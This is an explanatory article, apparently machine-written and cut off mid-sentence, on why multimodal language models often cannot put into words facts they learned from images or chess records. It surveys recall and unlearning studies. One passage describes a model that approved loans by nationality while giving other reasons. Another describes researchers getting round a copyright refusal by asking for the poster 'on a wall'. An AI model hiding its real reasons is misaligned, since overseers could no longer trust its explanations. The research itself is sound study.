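# Why language models cannot always put into words what they learned from images and games

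## The claim, and how language models learn from images and games

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to continue text that a user gives it. Many language models now also accept images, and some produce them. Each kind of data that a model takes in or puts out, such as text, images or sound, is called a modality. What a model learns in one modality does not always help it in another. For example, it can learn something from pictures or records of chess games and then fail to use it when a user asks about it in ordinary words.

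Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* with an invented player called Arvenbrock. A model trains on pictures of Arvenbrock's jersey, which has the number 10 on it. The captions give the player's name but never the number. When a user asks for a new picture, the model may draw the 10 correctly and still be unable to answer the typed question "What number is on Arvenbrock's jersey?" Across a set of such jerseys, one of the three models they tested drew 88% of the numbers correctly but got none of them right in text.

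The ability that fails here is cross-modal recall, which means answering in one modality from knowledge that training supplied only in another, without the source in the model's input. The source must be absent because a model can read the number off an uploaded photograph of the jersey without remembering it from training.

### A forum comment and its three readings

A commenter who signs as p.b. stated the claim clearly and in general terms in a 2025 comment on *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), a preliminary write-up on LessWrong, an online forum with much discussion of AI safety. *Do models say what they learn?* described a model that learned to approve loans by nationality and never gave nationality as its reason. p.b. replied that models usually don't know what they learn, because they have no "conscious access" to the skills and knowledge implicit in their predictions. p.b. wrote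 that a model trained on text and videos will be unable to talk sensibly about the videos until it also trains on data that connects the two, which might include clips paired with questions and answers about them.

In support of this claim, p.b. argued that if language models could put into words whatever they absorbed from any kind of data, researchers could train a model on any data they liked and ask it what it had found. Gemini, Google's family of models for text, images and video, would then have been a step change. But p.b. held that it was not, and concluded that models must lack this ability. The argument supports a weaker conclusion than that, because a model that could talk about only a fifth of what it had absorbed would have been similarly disappointing.

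Jan Betley, a researcher, replied that models "can tell you some things they have learned" and cited *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), by Betley, Bao, Soto and colleagues. In one of its experiments, also described in the blog post *Revisiting some OOR results* (2025), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers full of insecure code. When they asked it for the biggest downside of its code, it named the insecurity.

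Here p.b. conceded having overstated the claim for "these simple scenarios" and added that earlier results had pointed the same way. But p.b. also argued that the result was unsurprising, because the model probably had an internal signal for unsafe code before the extra training, could already report that signal in words, and was simply trained to keep it switched on. There is probably no equally simple signal for favouring Canadians, p.b. thought, though more powerful models might conceivably get that right too. Still, p.b. maintained that the examples in the original comment were orders of magnitude harder and reflected a fundamental limitation of transformers (the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models) as developers now train them.

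Nobody in the exchange tested this account, but it predicts that what a model can say about something it learned will depend on whether it had words for that thing beforehand.

The exchange leaves three readings of the claim, and they predict different results.

- No access. Knowledge gained in one modality stays there. Questions in text get answers no better than guesses, however the user phrases them, and only direct teaching of each answer helps.
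- Partial access. Some of the knowledge comes through unaided, and some does not. Text answers beat guessing for certain kinds of fact or skill, and the interesting work lies in finding out which.
- Conditional access. The model fails when asked plainly, but succeeds with the right prompt, or after bridging examples that concern other items.

The original comment claims that models have no access by default to what they learned from images and games, and that bridging data can fix this. After the concession, p.b.'s position is closer to partial access. The conditional reading is easy to test wrongly. A prompt leaves the model unchanged, so if a prompt that contains no hint of the answer brings the answer out, the model already had the knowledge. Bridging examples do change the model. If they include Arvenbrock's number, a correct answer about Arvenbrock proves nothing, so the test has to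 use players the bridging examples left out.

### Tokens, weights and training

A language model processes text as a sequence of numbers. A separate routine first cuts the text into tokens, which are short strings such as a common word, part of a rare word or a punctuation mark, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of training experiments at Meta on models with a vocabulary of about 128,000 text tokens.

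The model itself is a long chain of arithmetic. Its adjustable numbers, the weights, run into the billions, and everything that lasts from training lies in them. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. Training shows it real text and penalises it at each position by

penalty = −log p(the token that actually came next, given all the tokens before it)

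With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. This is next-token prediction, and developers repeat it over billions or trillions of tokens. The model needs a fact to predict the word after "The capital of France is", and it needs something like an ability to play chess to predict the next move in a game. The penalty does not depend on whether the model could describe what it has learned or explain how it makes either prediction.

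The first long round of such training is called pretraining. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, using the same method and changing some or all of the same weights. Researchers who study recall rely heavily on fine-tuning because it lets them teach the model a fact that cannot have appeared in pretraining, such as the jersey number of an invented player.

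In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating correct text. A program scores the answers, and training raises the probability of those that score well. In the loan experiment of *Do models say what they learn?*, a model with seven billion weights wrote eight responses to each application, each with some reasoning followed by a verdict. A response could earn up to 0.5 points for following the required layout, up to 0.5 for ending in either "approve" or "reject", and up to 2 for giving the verdict that the experimenters had marked as correct. In the main case, the verdicts marked correct were to approve every Canadian and reject every American. No points depended on the content of the reasoning, so a model could earn full marks while giving reasons unrelated to the rule it followed.

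Prompting does not change a model's weights. A prompt is the text, and in some models the images, that the model receives before it starts to answer. It can hold instructions, worked examples or a document to consult. In the loan experiment, the prompt cast the model as a loan officer who must judge whether the applicant was likely to repay. A prompt's effect ends with the conversation, but it can be large, and the same model may do badly under one wording and well under another. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out an ability that a model already has, by prompting or light training. In another comment, p.b. passed on a possible case from Twitter. Chat models could reportedly still play chess pretty well, but the layout of their inputs and outputs kept them from using the ability until a little fine-tuning recovered it. This account is second-hand, but it shows what conditional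 access would look like in practice.

### Two ways of adding images

Developers have added images to language models in two main ways, and the jersey test makes sense for only one of them.

The older way to build a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, starts from a language model that has finished its training on text. Developers add an image encoder, a separately trained network that turns a picture into a list of numbers summarising its content. They then train a connecting piece that converts those numbers into a form the language model can accept alongside its text tokens. Han and colleagues call this late fusion and object that it forces rich visual signals to conform to an existing language space. Some newer vision-language models mix images into the training from the start, which lets the internal representations of images and text develop together.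 Because both kinds of model output only text, a researcher can ask them about pictures from their training but cannot check their memory by having them reproduce the pictures.

A unified multimodal model both reads and produces text and images. Its training includes turning captions into images and images into words. Images must first be converted into a form that a transformer can process. In the default set-up of Han and colleagues, an encoder divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 16-by-16 grid and turns each cell into one token, so an image takes up 256 places in the sequence. Text and image tokens then pass through the same network, but the training goals differ. The model learns to predict the next token for text, and to turn random noise into the right image step by step. Other designs give images their own fixed vocabulary and predict them token by token, much like text.

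Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, point out that a gap between what a model has learned and what it can put into words is unsurprising in the early plugged-together systems, because encoders trained independently have little reason to learn exactly the same concepts. They did find it surprising in unified models, where the image and language components train jointly and one might expect both to draw on the same knowledge.

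That expectation may rest too much on the word "unified". According to Han and colleagues, developers made most models called unified by adding image abilities to a finished language model. Some also keep many separate components. The default model in their experiments processes text and image tokens with different weights in part of every layer. Of the three models that Li and colleagues tested, BAGEL has separate branches for understanding images and for generating them, while SenseNova-U1 works on pixels without a separately trained encoder. A result that holds for one unified model therefore needs checking on others, and a failure in one may reflect its particular construction as much as joint training.

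### Chess as a separate format

Chess is the other standard example, and at first it looks out of place. The usual records of chess games are text, so a model that plays from them and then fails to discuss its play has not crossed from one modality to another. It has crossed between formats, that is, between particular ways of writing information within one modality. The opening moves of a common opening, the Ruy Lopez, show how far apart these can be:

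```
Move list:
1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5

Board code (FEN):
r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 3 3

Prose:
White's bishop on b5 attacks the black knight on c6, which
defends the pawn on e5. It is Black's turn.
```

The move list uses algebraic notation, in which a letter from a to h and a number from 1 to 8 identify each square. "Nf3" means that a knight moves to f3, and a move without a capital letter, such as "e4", is a pawn move. Most computer files of chess games use Portable Game Notation (PGN), a standard from 1993 that adds details such as the players' names and the result. A move list doesn't show the board, so a person or program reading it has to replay the game to find out where the pieces are.

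The board code does the reverse, recording the position but little of how the game reached it. Forsyth–Edwards Notation, or FEN, is based on a shorthand that the Scottish journalist David Forsyth proposed in 1883 for recording adjourned games. It lists the board row by row from Black's side, using capitals for White's pieces, small letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. For example, "2n5" means two empty squares, a black knight and five more empty squares. The characters after the rows record whose turn it is (b for Black), which castling moves remain possible, whether a pawn can capture *en passant*, how many half-moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move, and the number of the current move.

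To a model, these are three quite different sequences of tokens. Long stretches of its training data may consist only of moves, and a model can become good at continuing them without any English. This makes chess a useful comparison with the jersey. Chess played this way involves no image encoder and no separate machinery for drawing, so if a gap appears between playing and talking, it must have a cause other than the divide between pictures and words. Chess is also a less clean test, because books and websites are full of games with commentary between the moves. These are bridging examples that nobody had to construct, and none exist for Arvenbrock's jersey.

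A model can also be shown a chess position as a diagram. p.b., who occasionally tests models this way, reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first to perceive the position correctly, but that it still went wrong as soon as the questions required reasoning. A model can therefore answer poorly because it misread the diagram or because it reasoned badly about the position, which is one reason why most tests of playing strength use text.

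The measure of that strength is the Elo rating, after the physicist Arpad Elo. It predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises a player's expected score to about 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to about 0.91. After each game, a player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected scores, so an upset changes it more than an expected win does.

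The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 300 points to every player in a group would change none of the predictions. A rating is therefore meaningful only within the pool of opponents that produced it. A model rated 1,800 from games against other programs is not necessarily as strong as a club player rated 1,800. The time allowed also matters, because a person plays better with two hours than with three minutes, while a model that answers immediately gains nothing from the extra time.

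A rating measures a skill, while answering the jersey question requires knowing a fact. Here, a fact is a single association, such as the one between Arvenbrock and the number 10. A skill is the ability to produce good results in cases that were not in the training data, such as finding a good move in a position that no one has played before. An explanation states in words why a model produced an output, and it is correct only if the reasons it gives are the ones that led to the output.

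That last condition is easy to overlook in chess. After the three moves above, Black's most common reply is 3...a6. Books on openings explain that the pawn attacks the bishop, pressing White to retreat it or exchange it for the knight. A model can play the move and repeat this reason correctly. But the reason may have played no part in the model's choice if it picked a6 because that move so often follows Bb5 in the game records.

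## Recall across modalities: drawing what cannot be described

Facts are easier to test than explanations because it does not matter how the model arrived at the right answer. Most of the evidence on what models can transfer between images and text is therefore about facts, and much of it comes from tests of cross-modal recall.

Such tests have to keep the source out of the model's input. This rules out uploading the picture and also searching the web, which could return the picture or a description of it.

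### Nine film posters

The study by Aerni and colleagues at ETH Zurich appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Its best-known experiment, from August 2025, uses film posters, which are likely to appear often in training data as pictures but rarely as detailed descriptions. The researchers chose nine famous posters, including those for *The Matrix*, *Inception*, two *Star Wars* films and the second Harry Potter film. In separate conversations, they asked ChatGPT-5 to draw each poster and to describe it. They identified each poster by the film's title and year and, where several versions existed, by the artist. They also checked by hand that ChatGPT had not searched the web.

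ChatGPT often refused to draw posters because of copyright. To get round this, the researchers uploaded a photograph of a white wall and asked how the poster would look on it. For the descriptions, they asked the model to be detailed and accurate, and not to mention anything that was not on the poster.

ChatGPT drew the Harry Potter poster nearly perfectly but made several mistakes when describing it. It put a lit wand in Harry's hand instead of a sword, and it added Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and Fawkes the phoenix, who are not on the poster. All four are in the film, so ChatGPT may have filled in the description using details from the story.

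Aerni and colleagues call this modal aphasia, after the loss of language that can follow brain damage. Another group of researchers uses a similar name, "Conduction Aphasia", for a different gap. In the example in The Decoder's *Chinese researchers diagnose AI image models with aphasia-like disorder, develop self-healing framework*, a model correctly identifies a beach on the left of a picture and waves on the right, then swaps them when it draws the scene.

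To grade pictures and texts by the same standard, the ETH group used another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Claude compared each drawing and each description with the real poster and noted anything it judged relevant. It then merged these notes into a single rubric and graded both the picture and the text against it. The Harry Potter rubric has 17 items. Thirteen are requirements, such as Harry wearing round glasses, and the other four rule out Dumbledore, Snape, Malfoy and Fawkes. The researchers repeated the procedure three times for each poster and corrected the rubrics by hand. They tolerated small changes to actors' faces and ignored all lettering except the title, because taglines and credits differ between releases.

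The grading distinguishes three kinds of error. An omission leaves out a required item. A minor hallucination includes the item but gets it wrong, like the wand in place of the sword. A major hallucination adds something not on the poster.

Averaged over the three gradings, the descriptions failed 45% of the rubric items and the drawings about 6%. The paper gives counts for every poster in one of the gradings, and these add up as follows.

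| Error | Descriptions | Drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions (122 requirements) | 19 | 3 |
| Minor hallucinations (same 122 requirements) | 24 | 3 |
| Major hallucinations (21 items that must be absent) | 20 | 0 |
| All errors (143 items) | 63 | 6 |

The descriptions' failure on 20 of the 21 items that must be absent is less informative than it looks. Nobody can list in advance everything that a poster does not show, so these items came from errors that Claude had already found in the same outputs. The descriptions were therefore tested on their own mistakes and were bound to fail. The drawings contributed no mistakes of this kind, and that does count as evidence. Without those 21 items, the descriptions still failed 43 of 122 requirements (35%) and the drawings failed 6 (5%), a ratio of about seven to one.

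The omissions are also open to doubt, because a description can leave out the stone arches behind Harry even if the model would have mentioned them when asked, whereas a drawing has to put something in the background. But the gap remains without the omissions, since the descriptions got 24 required details wrong and the drawings only three.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how common the problem is. The researchers chose posters that ChatGPT had memorised well, and when it produced several drawings they kept the most accurate. This was reasonable, because the question only arises when the drawing is good, but it means that the 45% and 6% figures apply to cases that favour drawing, not to ChatGPT's memory for pictures in general.

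In September 2025 the group tried to fix this by telling ChatGPT to visualise the poster before describing it. The model could not produce a picture partway through a written answer, but the instruction might still have helped it retrieve what it had stored. It did not help much. The descriptions again contained far more errors than the drawings, and every major hallucination was again in the text.

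### Invented faces and invented words

OpenAI discloses little about how ChatGPT-5 works, so the posters alone cannot show where the gap comes from. Aerni and colleagues therefore looked for the same gap in two unified models whose weights are public, Janus-Pro (seven billion weights) and Harmon (1.5 billion). Each is built on a language model with image encoders and decoders attached. Janus-Pro predicts an image token by token, while Harmon fills in the hidden parts of an image over several passes.

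The researchers fine-tuned only the backbone and froze everything else, so whatever the models learned in the experiment had to be stored in the weights that also produce their text.

In one experiment, Janus-Pro and Harmon learned to draw 600 invented people from their names. An image generator had made the original portraits, which covered every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessories. Each portrait was given a random first name and surname, such as Halsey Welson. After training, a vision-language model checked whether the portraits the two models drew had the right four features. The researchers also asked the models multiple-choice questions in text about each feature, with every possible answer listed. Guessing would get about 20% of these right.

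Both models drew the features accurately when given only a name. In text, their accuracy was about a third as high and barely better than guessing. Only Harmon's descriptions of accessories were clearly better than chance. Aerni and colleagues suspect that they overestimated Harmon's text accuracy, because they discarded incoherent answers instead of counting them as wrong. The models were also no better at describing the features they drew more accurately. Janus-Pro drew the right hair colour more often than the right eye colour, probably because eyes take up so little of a portrait, but its written answers were not more accurate for hair colour.

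The other experiment addresses the possibility that the models had only memorised 600 pictures and had learned nothing about eyes or hair that they could have put into words. Its 840 images each show one of seven shapes, in one of four positions, on a background with one of six colours and one of five patterns. The researchers gave each of these 22 options a made-up name, such as "leamasifer" for a triangle and "pectatinul" for one of the colours. Each image's caption consisted of the four names that applied to it.

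After training on 672 of the combinations, the models drew the other 168 with high accuracy. They had no memorised pictures of these combinations, so they must have learned what the individual words stood for. Yet when asked in text what each word meant, such as which colour "pectatinul" was, both models did badly, and in some categories they did no better than guessing. Janus-Pro put the shape in the correct position in about 97% of its drawings, but when asked which position a word referred to, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

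The exact scores for these categories mean little because there were so few words to ask about. Janus-Pro's best result in text was 23% for shapes, against 14% for guessing. With seven shape words and three training runs, this is about five correct answers where guessing would produce three. The small sample doesn't explain the gap between drawing and describing, though. There were only about twelve answers about positions, but a model that could describe positions as accurately as it drew them (97%) would have got nearly all of them right. The face results are statistically much stronger evidence, with 2,400 questions for each trained model.

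The made-up words also bear on p.b.'s suggestion that a model can report something it has learned if it already had words for it. Janus-Pro and Harmon had the words "triangle" and "red" long before this training began, but that was evidently not enough for them to use the words.

### A separate image generator, damaged text skills and a single frontier model

One objection to the poster experiment is that ChatGPT may pass the film's title to a separate image generator. The generator could have memorised the poster while the model that writes the text never learned it, in which case the gap would only be a difference between two models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, illustrate OpenAI's abilities with outputs from two separately named models, GPT-5 mini for text and GPT-Image-1 for pictures.

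Aerni and colleagues reply that GPT-5 probably represents images and text in a common form, because it can edit a picture accurately over several messages. Even if GPT-5 does call a separate generator, they argue, it probably passes on a representation that could also be turned into words. This is plausible, but a representation may carry enough information to guide an edit without containing the details of a poster that the generator has memorised. The results from Janus-Pro and Harmon are a better answer, because the researchers knew which weights had changed and still found the gap.

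Thousands of training steps devoted to drawing did not visibly damage those two models' general ability to answer questions in text. Aerni and colleagues gave the models a shortened general-knowledge exam before and after they learned the faces. Janus-Pro's score went from 45% to 47%, and Harmon's from 43% to 46%, although neither model was good at answering questions to begin with.

Because Harmon has a poor command of text, the researchers ran another check. They replaced the person's name in each question with a written description of the face, putting the features into German so that the model could not simply match words. Harmon still did poorly, but it clearly beat guessing, which it generally failed to do when it had only the name. Its poor command of text thus explains some of its errors but not all of them. In their jersey experiments, covered in the next section, Li and colleagues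 also added 10,000 unrelated questions and answers to the training so that the models would know how to respond, but the gap between drawing and text remained.

A harder objection to answer is that the evidence from frontier models comes from a single product. The ETH group also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Grok 3 and Grok 4, but none of them could draw the posters accurately, which a model must do to show modal aphasia for them. No one appears to have published a rerun of the poster test on a frontier model from 2026, so it is unknown whether today's leading models would still put Snape on the Harry Potter poster.

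Newer work on open models finds similar gaps. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three unified models, BAGEL, OmniGen2 and Show-o, on about 100 associations between words and pictures. Some of these replaced what a model already knew, for example by teaching it to treat a microwave oven as a rice cooker. The researchers taught the associations through either questions about images or drawing, then tested both skills. Training on questions greatly improved the models' answers but left their drawings nearly unchanged, while training on drawing greatly improved the drawings but barely changed the answers. A little more carried over between the two skills when the associations were new to the model and did not contradict anything it knew. The researchers held back only about 20 associations for testing, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

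The same study gives reason to doubt that models generally know more in pictures than in words. Its main test has 646 questions that a model can answer in text or by drawing. GPT-Image-1 answered 96% of the world-knowledge questions correctly in text and 68% in pictures. The gap doesn't measure recall alone, because many of the questions supply a picture and drawing a recognisable landmark is harder than naming it. Still, drawing probably worked better than describing for the posters because the study used posters that the training data shows more often than it describes.

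Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, tested the opposite direction, from text to pictures. They used knowledge editing, which changes specific weights to replace one fact with another. In their leading example, they edit a model to say that an apple is blue, then test whether it draws a blue apple when the prompt mentions no colour. They assembled 2,971 such edits and tried them on three unified models.

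Their best result for pictures came from a model called BLIP3o-4B. After editing, it completed 76% of the test sentences with the new fact, but only 18.5% of its drawings showed it. The comparison somewhat favors text, because an answer counted as correct if its first token was right, while many of the drawings had to show the edited object in a complicated scene. When the model first wrote out the relevant fact and then drew with that text in its input, drawings improved for every combination of model and editing method, by up to 18.6 percentage points. However, once the fact is in the input, the drawing no longer depends on recall alone.

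### Recognising people from pictures and descriptions

The face experiment's result nearly fits the no-access reading of p.b.'s claim, under which knowledge stays in the modality it came from. An earlier study, *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (Wen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), found much more transfer. Its motivating example was a personal assistant that learns to recognise its user's friends, either from photographs on a phone or from descriptions in messages.

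The researchers invented 100 people and gave each a name, a favourite number and a set of visible traits such as hairstyle, clothing and expression. An image generator made 101 pictures of each person, and a language model wrote 101 descriptions in the style of someone talking about a friend. The researchers kept one picture and one description of each person out of the training data for testing. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open vision-language model from Google, to name the person in a picture or description. Some copies of the model were trained only on pictures and others only on descriptions, but the tests used both.

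The table gives results for the four-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, from runs that also taught the model people's favourite numbers.

| Training material for names | Correct names from new descriptions | Correct names from new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 100% | about 35% |
| Pictures | 62–68% | 100% |

A model that had never seen a description of these people during training could thus name about two-thirds of them from a description. Some of this may be informed guessing, because the researchers chose names to suit each person's gender and one of eight demographic backgrounds, such as Korean or Mexican. A model that had learned only the list of names could rule out most of them for a Korean woman. If it always narrowed the choice to the right group and then picked at random, it would be right about 16% of the time. That is nearly half of the 35% but only about a quarter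 of the two-thirds, so guessing doesn't explain all of the transfer, especially from pictures to descriptions.

Wen and colleagues also measured the transfer rate, which is how much recognition from descriptions improves for each gain in recognition from pictures, or the reverse. They plotted accuracy in the modality that the model had not trained on against accuracy in the one it had, and took the slope of the line as the rate. Larger versions of Gemma 3 recognised more people in both modalities, but the transfer rate hardly changed across versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. This is evidence against the idea that the gap closes by itself as models grow, although it covers one family of models and less than a sevenfold range of sizes.

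Varying the training material had a similar effect. When a model saw the same picture of each person on every pass through the data, its accuracy began to fall after about 25 passes. With a new picture each time, it reached near-perfect accuracy, but the transfer rate again stayed about the same. The extra variety also helped the model recognize people from descriptions, and this ability kept improving after its recognition from pictures was almost perfect.

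Adding bridging examples to the training data did raise the transfer rate. These are captioned pictures that the model learns to describe, and they helped when they came from the same collection of invented people. Captioned photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, barely raised it. The model seems to need practice with the kind of picture and description in question, beyond the general ability to connect pictures with words that Gemma 3 already had.

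Prompting made no significant difference here either. Wen and colleagues tried adding "Try to recall knowledge learned from another domain" to the question, as well as a more specific hint that mentioned pictures and descriptions.

The gap also appears when researchers try to remove knowledge. Wen and colleagues took models that had learned the 100 names and trained them to give different ones. When they retrained a model in the modality in which it had first learned the names, recognition of the original names fell by similar amounts in both modalities. Retraining in the other modality had an uneven effect. A model that had learned from pictures and was then retrained on descriptions gave far fewer of the original names in response to descriptions, but still gave most of them in response to pictures. Someone who checked only the descriptions would wrongly conclude that the names were gone.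 A safeguard trained in one modality may therefore not cover another.

A side experiment suggests that models can also retain details from pictures that they can rarely state when asked. The researchers printed a number on each training picture, although the model only had to learn the person's name. They then tested whether the trained model predicted the name better when the picture carried that person's number than when it carried someone else's. After 100 passes, this comparison distinguished the right number from a wrong one with a score of about 70%, where chance is 50%. Direct attempts to make the model state the numbers almost always failed.

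### Changing the question and changing the answer

Of the two main studies, the persona study changes the modality of the input between training and test, while the ETH experiments change the modality of the output. In the persona study, a model learns to respond to a picture with a written name and must then give the same name in response to a description. In the ETH experiments, a model learns to respond to the name "Halsey Welson" with a picture and must then respond to that name with words.

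Changing the input is probably easier because the question supplies the details. Given a description of a man with a pink shirt and red hair, the model only has to name him. A vision-language model has also already learned to associate the words "red hair" with pictures of red hair. To the extent that it represents the picture and the description similarly, a name it learns for the picture will also apply to the description. The benefit of captions fits this account, since they teach the model to connect these specific pictures with their descriptions.

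Changing the output doesn't help the model in this way. The name "Halsey Welson" gives no clue to the colour of her eyes, so the model has to recall it. Training has taught it to produce certain image tokens after that name, but has never rewarded it for producing the word "green". The blue apple example supports this, because the input was always text and the problem appeared when the output became a picture.

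A result in the persona study supports this explanation more directly. In a test without pictures, some copies of Gemma 3 learned to respond to a description with both the person's name and their favourite number, and did so perfectly. Given only the name, they produced the right number 8% of the time. A name they had learned to give as an answer was nearly useless as a cue, much as in the "reversal curse", where a model that has learned that A is B fails to answer that B is A. The two-thirds success rate in the persona study therefore applies to recognising people, and does not suggest that the same models could have described someone from the name alone.

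The persona study and the ETH study are not a controlled comparison. The persona study used a vision-language model that cannot draw, while the ETH study used unified models that were weaker at answering questions. The studies also taught their models about different numbers of people and scored the answers differently. Any of these differences could explain some of the gap between the results. A better-controlled experiment would train copies of one unified model on the same people, some to name the portraits and others to draw them from the names, and then test both groups in text.

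## Knowledge that is stored and knowledge that can be reached

When a model gives the wrong number for Arvenbrock's jersey, it may never have learned the number, or it may have the number stored in its weights but be unable to put it into words. The typed answer looks the same in both cases, so further tests are needed to tell them apart.

Psychologists have the same problem with human memory. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, called information available if it is still in memory and accessible if the person can retrieve it. They played recorded word lists to 929 high-school students. The recording announced a category before each word or group of words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". The students then wrote down the words they remembered, some on sheets printed with the category names and others on sheets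 without them. For a list of 48 words from 48 categories, the students with the category names recalled 19.8 more words on average, an increase of 126%. Both groups had heard the same list, so the students without the category names probably had many of those extra words in memory too.

Category names also make guessing easier. On a list of 24 words in six categories, students given the names wrote down 3.1 more words than the others and got 1.7 more correct. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated that guessing would have added only 0.16 correct words. Tests that give a language model hints also need an estimate of how much guessing adds. Tulving and Pearlstone insisted that the groups differ only at the time of recall, because an earlier difference could change what people store. A prompt meets this condition, but fine-tuning does not, because it can change what the model stores.

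Language models can fail this way even when everything is text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography, a model could predict the first token of each fact in the biographies more than 99% of the time, yet it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. More than half of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name in the biographies. With five differently worded and reordered biographies per person, the score rose to 96.6%.

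To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from the model's internal state as it read a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the model reached the word just before the employer's name. From that word, it almost always could. The model had apparently learned which employer follows a particular birth date, home town and university, and a question that gives only the person's name doesn't supply those details. When the model had been trained on varied biographies, the classifier could identify the employer as soon as the model had read the person's name. The model trained on single biographies had therefore stored enough to complete a text that contained the fact, but it hadn't linked the person to the employer.

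### Three tests for stored knowledge

One test is whether the knowledge appears in another output. A model that draws the right number on Arvenbrock's jersey must have stored something about it, and so must a model that can finish a sentence from its training text. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models this way on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the article's text up to the answer, usually about 100 words, and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question. A model counted as having encoded a fact if most of its graded responses were right on at least one of these two tasks. It counted as knowing the fact only if most were right on each of four separate questions asked without the passage. Two of the four reversed the fact, for example by asking which band first played at a club instead of where the band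 first played.

By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. Part of this difference comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds once in two tries, but doesn't count as known if it fails even once in four. Other evidence doesn't depend on these definitions. GPT-5 answered 83% of the direct questions about encoded facts and 74% of the reverse ones. When Calderon and colleagues offered multiple-choice answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, so the models could recognise answers that they had trouble producing.

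If a model can express a fact in another kind of output, such as a drawing, that is good evidence that it has stored the fact. Failure is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because a model that has learned which country is larger may still lack the drawing skill to show it on a map.

Another test is whether the knowledge speeds up later learning. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced this method in 1885, using lists of nonsense syllables that he learned, left alone and then learned again. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, give his formula for the share of learning time saved:

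savings = (L − L_t) / L

Here L is the time it takes to learn the material at first, and L_t is the time it takes to relearn it after a delay t. If a list takes 20 minutes to learn and 12 minutes to relearn, the savings are 0.4. Ebbinghaus's savings after a day were about a third. The measure can detect memories too weak for any recall, but people also get faster just from getting used to the procedure. Unless learning proceeds at a steady rate, savings of 0.4 do not mean twice as much memory as savings of 0.2.

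Speech-recognition models show a similar advantage in relearning. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained models on one language and then switched them to another until they could no longer recognise the first. These models relearned their first language 14% faster than models that had never encountered it. The advantage held against models that had started with a related language, so experience with a similar language does not fully explain it. The traces of the first language lay mainly in the lowest layers, which process sound before the model identifies speech sounds. What the models retained was therefore more like sensitivity to how the language sounds than knowledge of its words. Faster relearning shows that something remains, but it can be much less than the original knowledge.

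The remaining test lets the model write out its reasoning before it answers, which many current models can do and developers call thinking. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, models built for thinking used it to recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not state directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded.

Reasoning can help a language model answer a question like where a band first played, even though there is nothing to work out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found two reasons for this in experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash. First, reasoning gives the model extra computation. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose from 21% to 26% on one set of questions and from 46% to 55% on another. Second, the model recalls related facts that help it find the answer.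 The researchers extracted these facts, removed any that gave the answer away, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, measured by whether any of several attempts was right. However, when the reasoning contained invented facts, the final answer was also more likely to be wrong.

An intermediate step can help a model make a good guess as well as recall a stored fact, and different versions of the test sometimes give different results. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports a test that uses the first token of an answer as a cue. Among the questions that models had failed, the cue recovered about 60% of those that thinking also recovered and 27–34% of those that thinking did not. Some of the answers in the second group may be stored facts that thinking did not recover. Others may be lucky guesses, because the start of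 a name rules out most other names.

### The invented facts of Knowledge Transfer Probing

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a procedure called Knowledge Transfer Probing, which compares how well a model draws facts with how well it answers questions about them. Arvenbrock's jersey is one of 350 invented items, 50 in each of seven categories. The other six categories are the colour of a font, the number of objects in a collection, the shape of a badge, the arrangement of stripes on a flag, the larger of two countries on a map and the title of a book. An image generator made a picture of each item and about 25 variants in different settings, and a vision-language model discarded those that showed the fact incorrectly, leaving 8,552 for training. A language model checked that neither the captions nor the invented names revealed the answers.

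The researchers define textual accessibility as the share of the facts that a model states correctly when asked in text, with no picture in its input. Visual accessibility is the share that it shows correctly when asked to draw the same items. For N facts,

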